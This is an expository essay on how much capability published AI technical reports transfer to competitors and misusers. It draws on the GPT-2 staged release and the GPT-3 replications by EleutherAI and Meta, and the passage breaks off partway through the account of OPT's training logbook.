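# Which details in frontier AI technical reports transfer capability to others

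## What technical reports contain and how transfer is measured

A technical report is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing how well the model performs and some of how the developer built it. A system card is narrower, covering the model's tested abilities, its risks and its safeguards, but little about training. Developers mostly decide for themselves what to include in either. Readers of these documents include researchers, customers, regulators, competitors and people who would misuse the technology. A published detail can transfer capability to a competitor or malicious user by letting them do something they otherwise couldn't, or do it sooner or more cheaply. How much capability a detail transfers depends on which stage of model development it concerns and who reads it.

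### How developers build a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The function contains billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and modify it.

A developer first chooses an architecture, the form of the function. Most leading models use the transformer, a 2017 design whose "attention" component lets the model draw on other positions in the text as it processes each word. The developer also sets hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, the batch size (how much text the model processes between corrections to its weights) and the learning rate (how large each correction is). Architectures have become fairly similar. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) compared the reference code of several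 open models and found that, apart from an optional switch, the attention component of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from that of Meta's older Llama by two added lines and two changed ones.

Developers then collect text from across the internet, clean it, filter it and remove duplicates, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts. This produces a data mixture, which combines particular sources in particular proportions. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on this mixture for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant. To make it useful to people, the developer continues with post-training, first training it on worked examples and then rewarding it for answers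 that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Finally, the developer serves the model, running it for users inside a product with filters, tools and an interface. The report says that since early 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

Compute, the total amount of calculation, is the largest bill. A common approximation, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, also use, puts training compute at

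C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, give an unusually complete example in *Olmo 3*. The institute is a non-profit that publishes its whole recipe: data, code, settings, training logs and weights. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, and its first pretraining stage used 5.5 trillion tokens, which by the formula comes to about 10^24 operations. Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens followed, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then a stage on long documents, then three kinds of post-training. All of this took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That price covers running the finished recipe and excludes most of the research behind it. A reader who wants to train a variant can reuse that research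 but still needs access to the chips.

### What the reports disclose

Few developers disclose that much. Türkoğlu drew a random sample of 40 reports on models with downloadable weights. Of these, 29 give the number of training tokens, 12 give the compute, and two describe the data mixture fully enough for someone else to rebuild it. One report gives all three. The count of two is uncertain because language models did the coding, no human has yet checked it, and the two main coders agreed poorly about data mixtures. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked their coding by hand and found a similar pattern under different criteria. All 41 of their entries describe the stages of training and 37 give the size of the data, but only three break the data down adequately by subject domain.

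Developers often disclose less in later releases. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within ten model families and found that disclosure scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in six. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and the share of each, but later Llama reports give broader categories. For models whose weights are private, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces how OpenAI went from publishing a long research paper to a report that omitted architecture and training compute, and then to separate system cards, launch posts and model pages.

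Even a detailed report may not show which features improved the model. Türkoğlu also counted 73 features of architecture or training that the 40 reports present as new. Only 19 come with a controlled test, in which the team trained with and without the feature at the same model size, on the same data, for the same number of tokens. For the other 54, a rival learns only that a successful team used the feature, and has to guess whether it helped. That guess is unreliable, because the earlier experiments that Türkoğlu cites found that most proposed changes to the transformer brought no improvement. Copying a whole recipe means copying its useless steps too, and identifying them takes compute.

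Disclosures come in ten main kinds.

| Disclosure | What a reader gains | What the reader must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Knowledge that a result is possible | The method, and everything after it |
| Architecture | The form of the function | Settings, data, compute |
| Hyperparameters | Settings that worked at one size | Data, compute, adjustment to other sizes |
| Scaling rule | A formula for dividing compute between model size and data | Data and compute |
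| Data mixture | Sources, proportions and filters | The text itself and the labour of processing it |
| Post-training method | A way to turn a base model into an assistant or a reasoner | A base model, examples or checkable tasks, some compute |
| Test results | A target, and hints about which approaches work | Nearly everything else |
| Safety methods | An account of how refusals, filters and monitoring work | Engineering, for a developer; a way round them, for an attacker |
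| Code | A working implementation | Data and compute |
| Weights | The model itself | Chips to run it on |

Code and weights are files that a machine can execute. The other details are words and numbers that someone has to turn back into a working system. Some of these categories overlap. An impressive test result is also an existence proof, and published code usually contains the architecture and many of the hyperparameters.

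### Three measures of transfer

Transfer is the difference between what a recipient can do with a disclosure and what the same recipient would have done without it. Nobody observes what the recipient would have done without it. A company that releases a similar model six months after a rival's report may have copied the report, or may have been five months away from the same idea when the report appeared.

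Compute saved is the most exact measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it by comparing an old training method with a new one. If the new method, given compute C/f(C), matches the old method given compute C, then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means the same result for half the compute. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a version of the smaller Olmo 3 model with a different architecture matched the original's prediction error on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 49 percent fewer. The gain is therefore about 1.5 measured by prediction error and about 2 measured by MMLU score.

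Time saved is how much earlier the recipient arrives. Historical dates sometimes show this directly. Otherwise, it can be calculated from compute saved, using an estimate of how fast the whole field's methods improve. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14. At that pace, a method that cuts compute to a third is worth about 13 months of the field's progress. More recent estimates of the pace are higher and disagree with each other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites one of about sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold. The same saving is worth about seven months at sixfold and three at sixtyfold, so any figure in months converted from compute depends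 heavily on the estimate used.

In experiments, a suitable measure of transfer is the share of a performance gain that a second team recovers. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test without a method, the method's inventors reach 60 with it, and a second team working only from the written description reaches 55. The second team has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75 percent. This share is a good measure of how complete the description is, but it doesn't include the resources the recovery took, and it overstates how much the description helped if the second team would have scored above 40 without it.

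### Effective compute: a worked example

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. *From AGI to ASI* likens the effect of a better algorithm to that of having more chips. For example, if a developer published a method that reached the same result with a third of the compute, another developer who adopted it would triple the effective compute of the chips it already had.

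One recipient owns a large cluster that can perform 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The new method triples the cluster's effective compute over those 90 days, to the equivalent of 9 × 10^25 operations with the old method. The recipient can train its planned model in 30 days, or use the full 90 days to train a better one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates from 809 models that ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 0.79. Tripling compute therefore raises the log-odds by 0.79 × log10(3), or about 0.38, which would lift a model's score from 50 percent to about 59 percent.

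Another recipient has no cluster, so it has no compute for the method to triple. It gains nothing from the publication until somebody else uses the method and releases a model.

A group with $1 million cannot afford a training run like Olmo 3's, which cost $2.75 million, but it could if the price fell to a third of that, about $920,000. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect, meaning that more actors can reach a given level of performance. They call the gain to the owner of a large cluster the performance effect. Because both happen at once, a capability can spread widely while the leaders keep their lead.

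A constant factor of three is a simplification. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient when combined, while multiplying the gains from separate tests predicted 21.7 times. Gains can also grow with scale. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design it displaced was 7.9-fold at an easy performance threshold and 29-fold at a harder one. This suggests that a method that saves two thirds on a giant run may save a small group much less. But these experiments used tiny models, with fewer than 30 million weights, and the larger figures are extrapolations.

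Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to compute. Among smaller models, they find that know-how matters far more, with some developers getting up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Despite the apparent conflict, these findings may well be compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who mostly tested architectures and training algorithms. The developer-specific advantage that Mertens and colleagues measure also includes the effects of good datasets, fine-tuning, the use of stronger models as teachers, and engineering skill, some of which a report can convey. If this reading is right, published details matter more below the frontier than at it, and details about data and post-training probably matter most.

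### Four kinds of recipient

Pilz and colleagues sort actors by compute into three groups: large investors who push the frontier, secondary actors with substantial but smaller budgets, and individuals or academics with very little. A study of disclosure should split the last group, because university laboratories and would-be attackers look for different information in the same report.

A frontier rival has chips, data and staff and may lack only an idea, so it can use a new scaling rule or training method in its next run. But it is also the recipient most likely to have the idea already, which reduces how much capability a report transfers to it. A developer with less compute has more to gain from efficiency, since a recipe that needs less compute may determine whether it can build a given class of model at all. Open research groups train small models or modify released ones, and they tend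 to publish what they learn, so capability transferred to them soon reaches everyone else.

A malicious user, as the term is used here, does not train large models, so architectures and scaling rules are almost useless to them. Weights are very useful to them, and cheap post-training methods and detailed accounts of how safeguards work may be too.

### Insights and weights

In July 2026 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how developers might protect their methods from theft. It defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for instance in efficiency or performance. The definition covers pretraining, post-training and serving, but excludes weights, raw datasets and knowledge that is already public.

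They describe an insight by six properties, four of which affect how hard it is to keep secret:

- Size: a tuning trick fits in a sentence, while a training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code.
- Access: some insights stay within a small team, and others have to reach engineers across the company.
- Medium: the insight may live in code, documents, weights or somebody's head.
- Observability: outsiders may be able to infer it from how the model behaves.

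The remaining two affect the insight's value to whoever obtains it. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful before something supersedes it or another team finds it independently.

Once a report is published, anyone can read it, so access and medium no longer limit transfer. The other four properties still govern how much a report transfers. A paragraph can convey a compact idea but not a bespoke pipeline. Publishing an idea adds little if outsiders could have worked it out from the product, or if several other laboratories will soon have it anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. For example, attention is the core of the transformer, yet it is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

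Their contrast between stolen weights and stolen insights applies equally to published ones. Someone with a model's weights can use its capabilities immediately, without further research. Someone with an insight needs compute, data and engineers to act on it, but can then apply it to one generation of models after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training technique that rewards answers people prefer. An adversary that had obtained it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it went on to train. Recipients without the necessary resources might still sell an insight to someone better equipped. Post-training and prompting techniques may also be cheap enough for an individual to apply to a public model.

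### Tacit knowledge and the laser study

Engineers belong on that list of requirements for their skills as well as their labour. Practitioners have skills that written descriptions leave out, which philosophers and sociologists call tacit knowledge, an idea Collins (2001) credits to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. The classic illustration is *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), for which the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a new type of gas laser, and later at the North American laboratories the technique had come from.

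A Canadian defence laboratory first operated the laser in 1968 but kept it secret until early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The first journal article appeared in June 1970, and a considerable literature followed. Nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken in someone who had worked at one. Of the 12 links through which the technique spread, four involved a person moving long term. One group built what they thought was an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed for reasons they could not identify, and they gave up.

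Some of this was deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that researchers publish enough to prove their own success, but always too little for others to repeat it. The builders also did not know which of their own details mattered. For one version, the source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One team found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked. Collins estimated that the lack of communication wasted perhaps six months and £2,000 in this one case.

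How far the laser findings apply to AI is debatable. Software can be copied exactly, unlike a laser, and a release like Olmo 3's includes the working system as well as a description of it. A prose report is more like the laser articles, since it may give the final learning rate but omit the failed runs that led to it. Ettinger and colleagues mention running each stage of post-training several times with different settings before they finished. Detail helps, but it may not replace contact with the people who did the work. Collins came across a later article so thorough that it listed manufacturers' part numbers, yet the laboratory that set out to follow it still began by phoning the authors.

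### Other channels

Knowledge also spreads by routes other than technical reports, and it is easy to credit a report with knowledge that came from elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues judged in 2023 that frontier developers were publishing so little that efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees changing companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights can be conveyed in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted worried most about human sources, including staff who accidentally reveal information at conferences and social events. Outsiders can also reverse-engineer a product by guessing at its architecture from its outputs and response times, or by training a model of their own on its answers, a practice known as distillation.

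Shared code also spreads a good deal of architectural knowledge. Türkoğlu examined the 48 architectures added to a widely used public library of model code in 2025 and found that 39 took at least two of their three core components from another model, most often Llama. This is partly due to the library's practice of writing new models as edits of old ones. Still, a team that starts from Llama's code learns Llama's architecture even if nobody there has read the report.

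Independent discovery is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Collins noted that a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the second, more complex version of the laser, although apparently neither had thought of the simpler first version. A full description of the second version could therefore have saved them at most six months, though a description of the first might have saved them much more time.

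## GPT-2: a model held back for fear of misuse

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not release in full until that November. It had 1.5 billion weights, a large number for the time, and was trained on 8 million web pages. It was similar in design to OpenAI's earlier model GPT but had more than ten times the weights and training data. OpenAI published a paper on the method but held back the full model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Outside teams then tried to rebuild it from what was public, and their attempts give some early evidence of how much capability a written description transfers.

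### The staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and released the paper, code for generating text, and a small version of the model. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It gave fake news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts and spam as examples of possible misuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but believed fewer would do so at first, leaving time for a debate about publication.

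OpenAI adopted its "staged release" plan only in May, MIT Technology Review reported. Under the plan, OpenAI published successively larger models while selected partners studied the full one.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes and a small part of the training data |
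| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a model legal agreement for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A model for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI's first posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Replication influenced the timing of OpenAI's releases. In May, OpenAI justified the second release partly by saying that many others could already train a model of that quality. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion weights. Some developers copied OpenAI's caution. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first withheld the large versions of Grover, a model they had built to generate fake news for research.

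With the last release, OpenAI reported its partners' findings. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small gain over the 774-million version made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 models to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. This showed that misuse was possible, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It also said that it could not know of every threat.

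### The replications

The day after the announcement, the machine learning researcher Jeremy Howard estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He reasoned that because the original GPT had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, a model ten times larger would need about 80 chips for a month. Those would cost roughly $50,000 to rent, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a successful replication to take at least a couple of months.

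In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a model of the same size. Leahy had never worked with a transformer before. According to Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), the project took about 200 hours and cost €600 to €800. That sum excludes by far the largest expense, a week on a big cluster of Google's AI chips, which Google provided free through a research programme.

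Leahy used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but the model was much worse. The usual measure is perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. Leahy's *Addendum* gives these results, measured with OpenAI's help:

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
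| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Omissions in OpenAI's paper may explain some of the gap. Leahy could not tell how the learning rate had changed during training, how OpenAI had used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network so that it memorises less), or how it had joined separate texts. But Leahy also made changes, such as favouring long documents and using a different algorithm to update the weights because the standard one needed too much memory. The results don't show how much each omission or change mattered. Leahy thought the model's faults would be easy to fix, but chose not to fix them or release the model.

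Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, came much closer. They had no experience with language models either. In August, shortly after OpenAI's third release, they published all 1.5 billion weights of their model. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) reports perplexities similar to the original's on most datasets. Training used about $50,000 worth of cloud compute, again donated by Google, which matches Howard's estimate.

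The Brown team started from Grover's published code, changed its training objective to match GPT-2's, and kept nearly all of its hyperparameters. They could modify a system that already worked, while Leahy had to build one from the description in OpenAI's paper. Two attempts by different people can't prove that this explains the different results, but it fits Collins's finding that nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone.

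OpenAI's own publications did help with the data. To select pages of reasonable quality, OpenAI had collected those linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of users' approval. Anyone could apply this simple rule to an existing public archive of Reddit posts. The Brown team did so, then extracted the text, kept the English pages, and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. They had to invent most of the cleaning steps because the paper barely described them. The resulting dataset, OpenWebText, remained in use after the model it was made for, with close to 500,000 downloads a month according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

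Other omissions still matter to people trying to match GPT-2. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) describes home-made models that predict test text better than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 but do worse after training to follow instructions. Thomas suspects that OpenAI trained on much more data than modern rules recommend for a model of that size, but had to infer the amount.

Withholding the weights therefore delayed public access to a comparable model by about six months, since the Brown model appeared in August. It is harder to say how much the paper sped up the replicators. The design was largely known from GPT, and Howard thought the most important disclosure was the demonstration of what a larger version could do. The secrecy may also have encouraged copying. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, suspects there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI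 had simply released the model, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 375*). The Brown team set out to show that replication was easy, which gives his view some support.

### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

The dispute over GPT-2 prompted a broader argument about publishing AI research. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publication causes more misuse than it prevents.

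Publishing AI research can help both attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have had the knowledge anyway, or if they can't use it. The biggest gains go to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. The zone differs for each kind of disclosure. A scientific insight helps highly skilled groups that had nearly discovered it themselves, code helps less skilled ones, and model weights help those who can't pay for training.

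Defenders benefit from published knowledge if it leads to a defence, or at least shows them that they need one. Publication protects people only if an effective defence is possible, affordable and able to reach those at risk. The design of a uranium centrifuge, for example, helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbour build a better bunker.

Software flaws are unusually well suited to publication, and it often makes sense to publish them after giving the maker time to respond. A programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers were borrowing this reasoning. Gokaslan, for instance, told them that publication of a software flaw is often delayed by only about a month, and criticised OpenAI's much longer delay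 with GPT-2 on that basis.

They argue that AI is different because its misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to patch. For example, criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Detection software is only a partial defence because attackers can adapt to it. Grover's developers found that the fake articles that got past their detector were harder to detect than the rest.

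OpenAI's own figures show how hard detection was. Its detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a practical system would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 percent. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written, a detector that caught 95 percent of them but also flagged 5 percent of the genuine ones would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 genuine ones.

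From these premises, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and that this happens more often than with software flaws. They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That question differs from how much capability one report transfers, because if every team close to a result holds back, attackers may have to wait much longer for it.

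### The case for openness

Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguishes destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones. Zhang argues that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. His example is Photoshop. Stalin's retouched photographs deceived people who didn't know photographs could be altered, but most people now know they can. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that constant suspicion is a burden and may lead people to distrust true information too.

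Zhang also points out that open code lets researchers check each other's claims and build on each other's work. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave such benefits out of their analysis, so publication that harms security by their analysis could still be worthwhile overall. Zhang would accept briefly delaying a risky model's release if the developer committed to a date, which narrows the gap between the two positions.

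Howard did not reach a firm view on whether OpenAI should release the model, but he made a different case for doing so. He argued that a foreign government that wanted to influence an election could easily spend $100,000 on its own GPT-2, so withholding the weights would mainly stop small organisations, including those trying to understand and counter such campaigns. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that many other attackers have far less money and skill. They expect much of the defence to come from large technology companies, which could probably make the relevant discoveries themselves. Published weights are therefore less useful for defence if a few large platforms do most of it than if a broad community of researchers and volunteers does.

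### What the absence of misuse shows

The wave of fake text that OpenAI feared did not arrive in 2019, and Clark largely agrees with the company's critics. He wrote in 2024 that all the misuses OpenAI listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better models and on a smaller scale than he had expected. He thinks OpenAI should have run more experiments to support its warnings, and that it overestimated how many people could or would use such a raw tool. Disruptive uses spread once products such as ChatGPT made the technology simple to use. Clark also doubts that anyone could have contained GPT-2 for long, because the cost of training it fell more than a hundredfold in five years. Willison (2024) describes a reproduction of the smallest version that took 90 minutes and cost $20.

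In 2025 OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research there who had worked on the release, objected. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage said OpenAI had released the model gradually and shared what it learned at each step, and that many security experts had thanked the company at the time. He was more concerned about later models, and argued that requiring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back is "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

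Releasing GPT-2's weights seems to have done little harm, although OpenAI could not see everything that people did with them. But that is little guide to models with abilities that GPT-2 lacked. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at hacking. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws. In a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor had managed two in several hundred attempts. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls the episode a repeat of the 2019 routine and notes that Anthropic later added some safeguards and put the model on sale. Still, Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019, when the case for caution rested largely on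 samples of text and imagined uses.

### Proposals for publication, and what survives

Some of the ideas behind staged release predate GPT-2. A 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, with Brundage as lead author, urged researchers to consider misuse when setting priorities and to borrow practices from fields such as computer security. After GPT-2, OpenAI recommended combining staged release with early access for research partners. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had worked with OpenAI on the question, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, with six recommendations for responsible publication.

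*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed having outsiders audit a model while its release is still under way. A neutral "staged release board" would decide who gets early access, so auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing that access.

Releasing weights in stages, by model size, did not become standard practice. The engineer Chip Huyen said in 2019 that it had not been very useful for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent. According to The Decoder, developers turned instead to testing models before release and adding safeguards. Many also kept the weights on their own servers. A leak can cut a staged release short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service.

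AI developers still give selected partners early access. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a version for general use with added restrictions (*Behold Mythos!*, 2026). Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning supports delaying general release in this case, because defenders can patch software flaws. Documentation has also grown, from OpenAI's short "model card" on GPT-2's limitations and biases to Anthropic's 244-page system card for Mythos Preview. The proposal for a neutral board has had less influence, and Anthropic itself decided who received early access to Mythos Preview.

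## GPT-3: a detailed paper without weights, code or data

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI introduced in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input. OpenAI published a long paper with most of the training settings, but did not release the weights, training code or data. By the summer of 2022, EleutherAI (a research collective of mostly part-time volunteers), Meta and BigScience (an international collaboration) had each trained models on the same general plan and released the weights. We can judge fairly well from their experiences how much the paper helped each group and how much work it left them to do.

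### What the paper contained

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models of different sizes and gives the same details for each. Three are shown here. Width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token inside its layers.

| | Smallest | Second largest | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 125 million | 13 billion | 175 billion |
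| Layers | 12 | 40 | 96 |
| Width | 768 | 5,140 | 12,288 |
| Batch size (tokens) | 0.5 million | 2 million | 3.2 million |
| Learning rate | 6.0 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 0.6 × 10^-4 |
| Training compute (operations) | 2.25 × 10^20 | 2.31 × 10^22 | 3.14 × 10^23 |

(The width of 5,140 is probably a misprint. The model has 40 attention units of 128 values each, which makes 5,120, and Meta used 5,120 in its own version.)

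An appendix describes how the settings changed during training. The learning rate rose over the first 375 million tokens, then fell along a smooth curve to a tenth of its peak. The batch size started at 32,000 tokens and grew. OpenAI also capped the size of each correction to the weights, a precaution called gradient clipping, and gave the value of the cap. Leahy had been unable to find the learning rate schedule for GPT-2, so publishing the one for GPT-3 was an improvement for anyone trying to copy the model.

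The paper is nearly as specific about data. About 60 percent of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 22 percent from an expanded version of GPT-2's collection of pages linked from Reddit. Two collections of books supplied 8 percent each and Wikipedia 3 percent. OpenAI did not sample these sources in proportion to their size, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used less than half of the Common Crawl text. To filter Common Crawl, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to distinguish curated text from raw web pages, kept mostly the pages that scored well, and removed near-duplicates. This reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

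A reader could imitate this procedure but not rebuild the dataset. The paper calls the book collections "Books1" and "Books2" and describes them only as internet-based. It also leaves out how many chips OpenAI used, how long training took, and whether any runs failed. OpenAI offered the model through a paid online service, where outsiders could send it text and read its answers without seeing the weights.

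### GPT-NeoX-20B

A team at EleutherAI that included Leahy began work on the GPT-NeoX code in December 2020, hoping to match GPT-3. In February 2022 it released a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) explain in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they used the GPT-3 paper as a guide because searching for good settings was impractical at that size. OpenAI had not trained a 20-billion-weight model, so they interpolated between the learning rates for the 13-billion and 175-billion-weight models. The rate they print, 0.97 × 10^-5, is outside that range and is presumably a misprint for 0.97 × 10^-4. They used the 175-billion-weight model's batch size because it made training faster.

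The EleutherAI team's changes included a newer method of representing word order and a weaker setting for weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. They chose that setting after trying it on small models. GPT-3 alternated between ordinary attention and a sparser kind that covers fewer positions. The team knew this but used ordinary attention throughout because it was simpler to implement.

The code and the data were the larger jobs. The team built its code on Megatron and DeepSpeed, two public packages for splitting a model across many chips. For training data, EleutherAI had assembled the Pile, a public collection of 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, legal documents, computer code and subtitles. Like GPT-3's training data, the Pile repeated the sources its makers thought best, but its contents were very different. Black and colleagues call the training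 data "the biggest known unknown factor" in comparing their model with GPT-3.

They discovered too late to restart the run that the model applied two separate normalisation steps where they had intended a single shared one. Small experiments suggested that this coding mistake made no difference. They thought the settings borrowed from OpenAI were almost certainly no longer the best ones, because they had changed the architecture, the data and the way the model divides text into tokens. Even so, the model beat a 13-billion-weight model from Meta on 22 of 32 tests.

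EleutherAI had too little computing power to train a model with 175 billion weights, and more detail from OpenAI would not have changed that. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied it with 96 chips, each performing about 117 trillion operations per second. At that speed, GPT-3's training run would have taken almost 11 months, even without interruptions. On the cluster that Meta used, it would have taken about 25 days.

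### OPT-175B and its logbook

Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with the same width and the same number of layers and attention heads as GPT-3. The team largely followed OpenAI's other settings too, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training, but ended up with twice GPT-3's learning rate and a smaller batch. For data, they combined existing public collections, including part of the Pile and a large set of Reddit conversations. They left out some of the Pile because it seemed to make training less stable in tests on a model with 1.3 billion weights.

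*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) gives unofficial minutes of a talk in which Susan Zhang, who led the work, described its early stages. Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 chips for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days of continuous running, which left two months to prepare. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. They began with settings from their own laboratory's earlier work, then made many changes, including trying to move towards the settings in the GPT-3 paper. They also found a fault in the code that divided the model between chips. The eleventh attempt was meant to be the full run, but it also ran into trouble.

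Meta published a 114-page logbook in which the engineers on duty recorded what went wrong. Lockwood reports in *OPT-175B* that the logbook runs from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, and that the job was training for only 52 to 59 percent of that time. Zhang and colleagues describe two main kinds of trouble.

The first was broken hardware. Over two months, failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. For each manual restart, the engineers paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They estimate that the system also restarted itself more than 70 times.

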